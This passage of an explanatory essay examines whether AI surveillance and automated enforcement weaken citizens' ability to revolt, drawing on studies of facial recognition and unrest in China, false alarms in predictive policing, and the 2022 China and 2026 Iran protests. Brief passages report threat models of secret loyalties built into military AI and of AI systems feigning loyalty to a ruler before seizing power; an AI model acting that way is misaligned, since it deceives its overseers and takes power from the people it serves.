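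Automation could also create new insiders who threaten the ruler. Forethought warns that the head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into military systems, or a small group could hack them, and either could then stage a coup with few human accomplices. Unlike Tullock's plotters, someone who commands enough machines does not need to worry about whether others will join in. Automated enforcement could therefore make popular uprisings hopeless and still leave the ruler vulnerable to a coup.

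### Cheap weapons and machines with their own goals

In August 2026, Goldstein and Salib questioned in *Liberalism Forever* whether the risk of revolution will fall at all. They defend markets and democracy as institutions for the far future, drawing partly on Acemoglu and Robinson, who argue that when the poor threaten to revolt, the rich may promise to share their wealth, but the poor have no reason to believe they will keep that promise once the threat passes. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible because the vote is hard to take back. Goldstein and Salib accept that elites would have no special incentive to make such promises if the threat disappeared for good.

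One reply to the argument is that new technology might empower citizens as well as the state. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, technical progress may make very destructive weapons cheap enough for ordinary people to obtain. Rulers would then have more to fear from their citizens. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, governments, and free societies* that human-level AI could strengthen state surveillance and control, or could empower private groups so much that the state loses its legitimacy.

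A weapon of this kind would overcome Tullock's objection that one person makes no difference. Even with a 90% chance of detection, someone who could raise the chance of victory by more than about 12 percentage points would have reason to use it for the public good. But a small group could use the same weapon against a good government, or for a cause that most people oppose. Fear of such groups gives rulers a strong reason to extend surveillance but no particular reason to share wealth with the majority. MacAskill and Moorhouse list stopping bioterrorists among the possible benefits of surveillance.

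Ordinary weapons do not seem to have given citizens much protection. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reports little correlation worldwide between democracy and a heavily armed population. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet they needed NATO air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. This is only weak evidence against Goldstein and Salib, because far more destructive weapons might deter rulers where rifles do not.

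Von Knebel also doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason elites accepted democracy and gives more weight to their need for large armies and educated workers. If that is right, losing the threat of revolt matters less than Carvalho suggests. However, AI could also replace the soldiers and workers, and elites could then lose this reason to accept democracy too.

Goldstein and Salib also reply that machines may not obey. AI agents may have goals that conflict with a ruler's, and if they are poor they may want redistribution too. This is a serious problem for any ruler who relies on automated enforcement, but machines that disobey a ruler do not necessarily help the public. A ruler might also secure the machines' loyalty by giving them energy and computing power while leaving people with nothing. Forethought considers a coup that succeeds at first, but in which the AI systems are only pretending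 to be loyal and later seize power for themselves.

Citizens might also keep some power without being able to revolt. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its people. Goldstein and Salib answer that if citizens owned the AI, the state would still depend on them for revenue, and they could refuse to pay taxes or threaten to stop production. They would have this leverage only as long as the state respected their ownership. Goldstein and Salib think a democracy could easily expropriate a single company that owned all AI labour. A dictator with automated enforcement could do the same to millions of small owners.

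### Resistance before automation is complete

Another objection is that people will resist before all this can happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* neglects collective action and assumes that AI-enhanced security forces will hold off a revolution. Disruptive technology has often led to organised resistance. The Luddites broke power looms in England in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička adds that AI now threatens the jobs of many skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise, and that the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause serious conflict before the technology arrives.

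Timing matters because people could resist while the probability of detection is still low and the army is still human. But stopping a surveillance state is itself a public good, so the prospect of losing the chance to revolt does not solve Tullock's problem. Jedlička also accepts that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. The precedents show that AI is likely to meet resistance, but not that the resistance will succeed.

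Defenders of the AI argument can therefore accept that people will protest and still answer Jedlička, but they need to show that the state can act on what it learns about the protesters. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that autocrats still depend on people to act on this information, and that those people can shirk, disobey or defect. As long as that is true, better cameras alone cannot raise the detection probability to 90%.

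## What surveillance has done to protest so far, and where it falls short

The main statistical evidence on AI and protest comes from China. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news events. They then searched about three million government contracts for purchases of facial recognition by local police and other security agencies.

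### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area roughly the size of a large city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The police also bought more cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

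Because the police buy AI where there is trouble, a simple comparison could make it look as if AI causes unrest. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather. Some weather makes unrest more likely, especially on days when there is also unrest elsewhere in China, and the police have no control over it. The researchers could therefore ask whether the same weather led to less unrest in places where the police already had more facial recognition. Their baseline estimate is

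unrest = (0.92 − 0.23A) × W + other terms

where W is the amount of unrest the weather would predict and A is the police's stock of facial recognition, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The table compares places with an average stock to places one standard deviation above it.

| Technology | Effect of weather, average stock | Effect of weather, larger stock | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
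| Police facial recognition | 0.92 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Police facial recognition combined with cameras | 0.91 | 0.34 | 62% |
| Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | 0.94 | 0.89 | 5% |

The last reduction is too small to distinguish from chance, and cameras without facial recognition did not reduce unrest. This suggests that the police's use of AI reduced unrest, rather than a local government's interest in new technology. But the first result is only weakly significant, and its margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The result is somewhat stronger when the researchers control for population.

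The weather is random, but prefectures choose how much facial recognition to buy, and those that buy a lot may differ in other ways, such as having more informers. Beraja and colleagues found that past unrest, police hiring and the ambitions of local leaders did not explain the result. Only about a quarter of the events were protests. The rest were demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott, though the pattern was similar for all three.

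The study is weaker evidence about revolutions. It excludes national events, and the ruling party was never close to losing power in those years. The weather also mostly affects people who are nearly indifferent between protesting and staying home. A slightly higher chance of detection would also deter someone who stays home because of a thunderstorm, but that does not show what it would take to stop a determined rebel. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

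*AI-tocracy dynamics* (Gomes, 2026) extends the idea in a mathematical model rather than testing it on new data. In the model, a harsh autocracy can make rapid progress in AI if its surveillance works well. If it cannot extract useful data from what people do, output falls and AI declines as rule becomes harsher.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, note that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded a growing number of protests in China even as digital control has tightened. This is compatible with Beraja's result, since AI could prevent some protests while grievances over unpaid wages and seized land cause even more. Nobody can count the protests that surveillance prevented. An MIT economist told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024), that autocracies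 may come to look less violent because they can discourage unrest before it starts.

Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that Russian police had used facial recognition in the arrests of hundreds of people, according to The Signal's *The other AI* (2023). At first the police used it to find people who had joined demonstrations. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they began using it to intercept people on their way to protest.

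### False alarms and missed opponents

Stopping known activists is easier than finding unknown ones. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that any ruler who tries to predict opposition faces a "calibration dilemma". Software can estimate how dangerous each person is, but someone has to decide how high the estimate must be before the police act. If that threshold is low, the police punish many innocent people and provoke a backlash, and if it is high, they miss real opponents.

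The problem is severe because opponents are rare. Suppose that 1,000 people in a country of 10 million are organising a revolt, and that the software correctly classifies 99% of organisers and 99% of everyone else. It would flag 990 organisers and 99,990 of the other 9,999,000 people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged would be organisers.

Changing the alarm threshold trades one kind of error for the other. The middle row below is the example just given, and the other two rows use made-up error rates.

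| Alarm threshold | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Others flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 99.9%, wrongly flags 5%) | 999 | 1 | 499,950 |
| Medium (catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%) | 990 | 10 | 99,990 |
| High (catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 700 | 300 | 9,999 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, but a more accurate model would. If the software caught the same 990 organisers but wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 innocent people, it would flag about 1,000 of them instead of nearly 100,000.

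A second check would help just as much. Suppose the police put everyone flagged through another test that is also 99% accurate, and that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. About 980 organisers and 1,000 others would remain flagged. Twenty-five officers spending half an hour on each person could do this by hand in about a year, and AI could do it much faster. But the mistakes may be related, because two programs trained on the same police files may both flag an organiser's innocent flatmate.

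Anastasopoulos and Lian raise two further problems that better accuracy on past data would not solve. People change their behaviour once they know what the software looks for, by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. Local officials also distort the data, hiding unrest when their superiors want stability and exaggerating threats when they want vigilance.

However, the dilemma applies mainly to predicting who will rebel. Once a crowd has gathered, almost everyone there is a participant, and the police only need to work out who they are. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is better at confirming a suspect's identity than at picking unknown dissidents out of millions. A regime that can't prevent a revolt could therefore still be good at finding the participants afterwards, which is what the detection probability measures.

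Punishment can still deter people when there are false alarms. A potential organiser cares about how much acting raises her chance of being punished. With the low alarm threshold, the software flags 99.9% of organisers and 5% of everyone else. If the police punish everyone flagged and each punishment is a loss of 20,000, organising raises her expected loss by about 19,000, leaving aside the chance that the revolt wins. Punishment would stop deterring her only if staying quiet became nearly as dangerous as organising. The greater risk for the regime is that the people it wrongly punishes, and their families, become angry enough to accept the danger.

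People may also overestimate how much the police can see. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) describes citizens who would once have marched but now weigh the risk and stay at home. The article is commentary and does not measure this effect, but its description is close to Tullock's account of how people decide. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such exaggerated fear a "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. The bluff requires few resources, but it depends on preference falsification and can fail quickly once people see the system make mistakes.

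### What the ruler does not know

Fear also hides discontent from the ruler. Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. Repression can leave a dictator less secure because he no longer knows who opposes him. In *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) model this problem formally. In their model, when a regime is repressive enough, neither the ruler nor the opposition can tell how popular he is, so he may mobilise his forces when there is no threat or hold them back when there is one.

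One way out of the dilemma is to hold elections that opponents can contest but are unlikely to win. These reveal some of the discontent in a controlled way. Gehlbach and colleagues find that a ruler who manages information like this may be able to repress people more. The dilemma can also obscure how repression helps the ruler by keeping his opponents ignorant of each other. In Kuran's theory, that ignorance is what stops a revolution from starting.

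AI could replace such elections if it could infer what people really think from their data. Research on Chinese censorship suggests this is hardest where repression is worst. According to an abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI censored less accurately after more censorship and repression, because people had adapted and the training data contained less useful information. Accuracy fell furthest in crises, when people showed their real opinions, and more data did not easily solve the problem. Today's models are much better at interpreting text, but they still have little to interpret if people keep their opinions to themselves.

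AI is more useful against officials who hide bad news. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) explains that China's leaders want to watch events directly instead of relying on local reports. Two regional systems, around Beijing and Shanghai, together cover more than 20% of the population, but information from Tibet still passes through several layers of officials. Cameras can show the leadership that a crowd is forming, but not how many people at home would like to join it.

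### The last-mile problem

Even a ruler who knows exactly who protested needs someone to punish them. Lian calls this the last-mile problem. If too few police are able or willing to punish protesters, the detection probability falls, because it includes only participants whom the regime can punish.

Suppose 300,000 people march and cameras identify 270,000 of them, but the police can arrest only 3,000 in the following week. Each marcher then has a 1% chance of being punished if the revolt fails. If the revolt has an even chance of success and the harm from punishment is set at 20,000, each marcher's expected harm is 100, which is no more than in the earlier example of a growing crowd without AI.

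But the police can keep the records. If the regime survives and the police go on arresting 3,000 people a week, they will arrest 156,000 in a year, or 52% of the crowd, and the expected punishment will rise to 5,200. A large crowd may therefore protect its members only until it disperses, unless the protesters win or the police stop making arrests. If half the officers quietly avoided making these arrests, the expected punishment would fall to 2,600.

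Some punishments hardly need officers. Weber notes that a digital system can block a person's train ticket or stop their car from starting. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' covid health codes red, which kept them from travelling to a protest. Someone still had to order this, but it stopped the depositors without anyone having to confront them. The incident also damaged trust in the codes, which were meant for public health.

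Physical force is much less automated than surveillance. As of October 2025, robots in China could identify suspicious behaviour but were not allowed to arrest anyone. Police in Hangzhou had introduced a humanoid robot that March, as part of a network that included drones and driverless cars. Weber expects robots to start arresting dissidents, but the state still relied on millions of informers and on officers who visited people in person.

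*Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez et al., 2025) describes current surveillance systems as having "no human in the loop". This is true of some decisions about whom to target, but those systems still need people to make the arrests. Yet having a person involved is not always much protection. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six systems, including one used in China and one in Russia, and finds that users often failed to follow the rules for human oversight. An officer can refuse to arrest someone the software names, but may never learn enough about the case to want to.

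Rulers can also use AI to watch their own staff. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) argues that combining official records allows leaders to identify and punish disloyal civil servants on a large scale. Making shirking riskier in this way would partly solve the last-mile problem without robots. But the people being watched may have enough power to resist. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from those officials.

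Replacing officials entirely with machines would make a ruler dependent on the engineers who run them. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that these engineers could delay warnings or disable a recognition system while a challenger took over. They are the kind of insiders Tullock thought dangerous. Many autocracies would also depend on foreign suppliers. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for everyone until the end of the month.

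Highly capable AI could eventually maintain itself and replace most engineers, and one researcher told Gunitsky that it soon would. The theoretical case for loyal machines assumes roughly this capability. The systems in use in 2025 and 2026 were far from having it, especially those used for crowd control.

### China in 2022 and Iran in 2026

Surveillance did not prevent large protests in China or Iran. On 13 October 2022, banners appeared on a bridge in Beijing demanding elections and the removal of Xi Jinping. On 24 November, a fire in Ürümqi killed ten people, and many blamed the covid lockdown. Thousands of people then protested in several cities, with the largest demonstrations in Shanghai, more than 3,000 kilometres from the fire. Weber thinks the protests were probably the largest against the government since Tiananmen Square.

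Protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without any forbidden words. On 7 December, the government announced its biggest relaxation of covid rules since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some of the protesters.

Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as an example of the calibration dilemma, with a regime that controlled people too tightly and then suddenly let go. The protests are weak evidence for the dilemma, because people were angry about the lockdowns more than about errors in software, and the policy was also hurting the economy. Threshold theories fit the protests better. The fire gave people in many cities the same reason to act at the same time, and holding up a blank page may have seemed safe enough for those who would not have carried a slogan. The protesters got much of what they wanted on covid without coming close to overthrowing the government.

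In Iran, the threat to the regime was much greater. After the 2022 protests, which began over the rules on women's dress, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke those rules, but many women continued to defy the rules. In January 2026, millions of people took to the streets in all 31 provinces, in the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. The regime responded with live ammunition and brought in foreign Shia militias, and it survived. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

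The cameras did not keep people at home, but they were enforcing a dress code, which is a different task from identifying millions of rebels. Tullock's calculation explains the turnout no better than it explains the East German crowds of 1989. Safety in numbers is more plausible, but without knowing what people expected when they joined, we cannot rule out that many were willing to take the risk.

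Tullock's theory and Apolte's model explain the outcome better, since enough of the regime's forces stayed loyal and were willing to shoot to kill. The foreign militias may have made defection less likely, because their fighters have fewer ties to the crowd and less reason to fear what their neighbours will think. They may have given Iran's rulers some of the obedience that Kulveit and colleagues fear machines will provide.

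Elsewhere, protesters have succeeded despite the spread of digital repression. Feldstein and Joshi report in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) that the average country's digital repression score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. In the same period, young people who organised with smartphones and social media forced the leaders of Bangladesh and Nepal from office.
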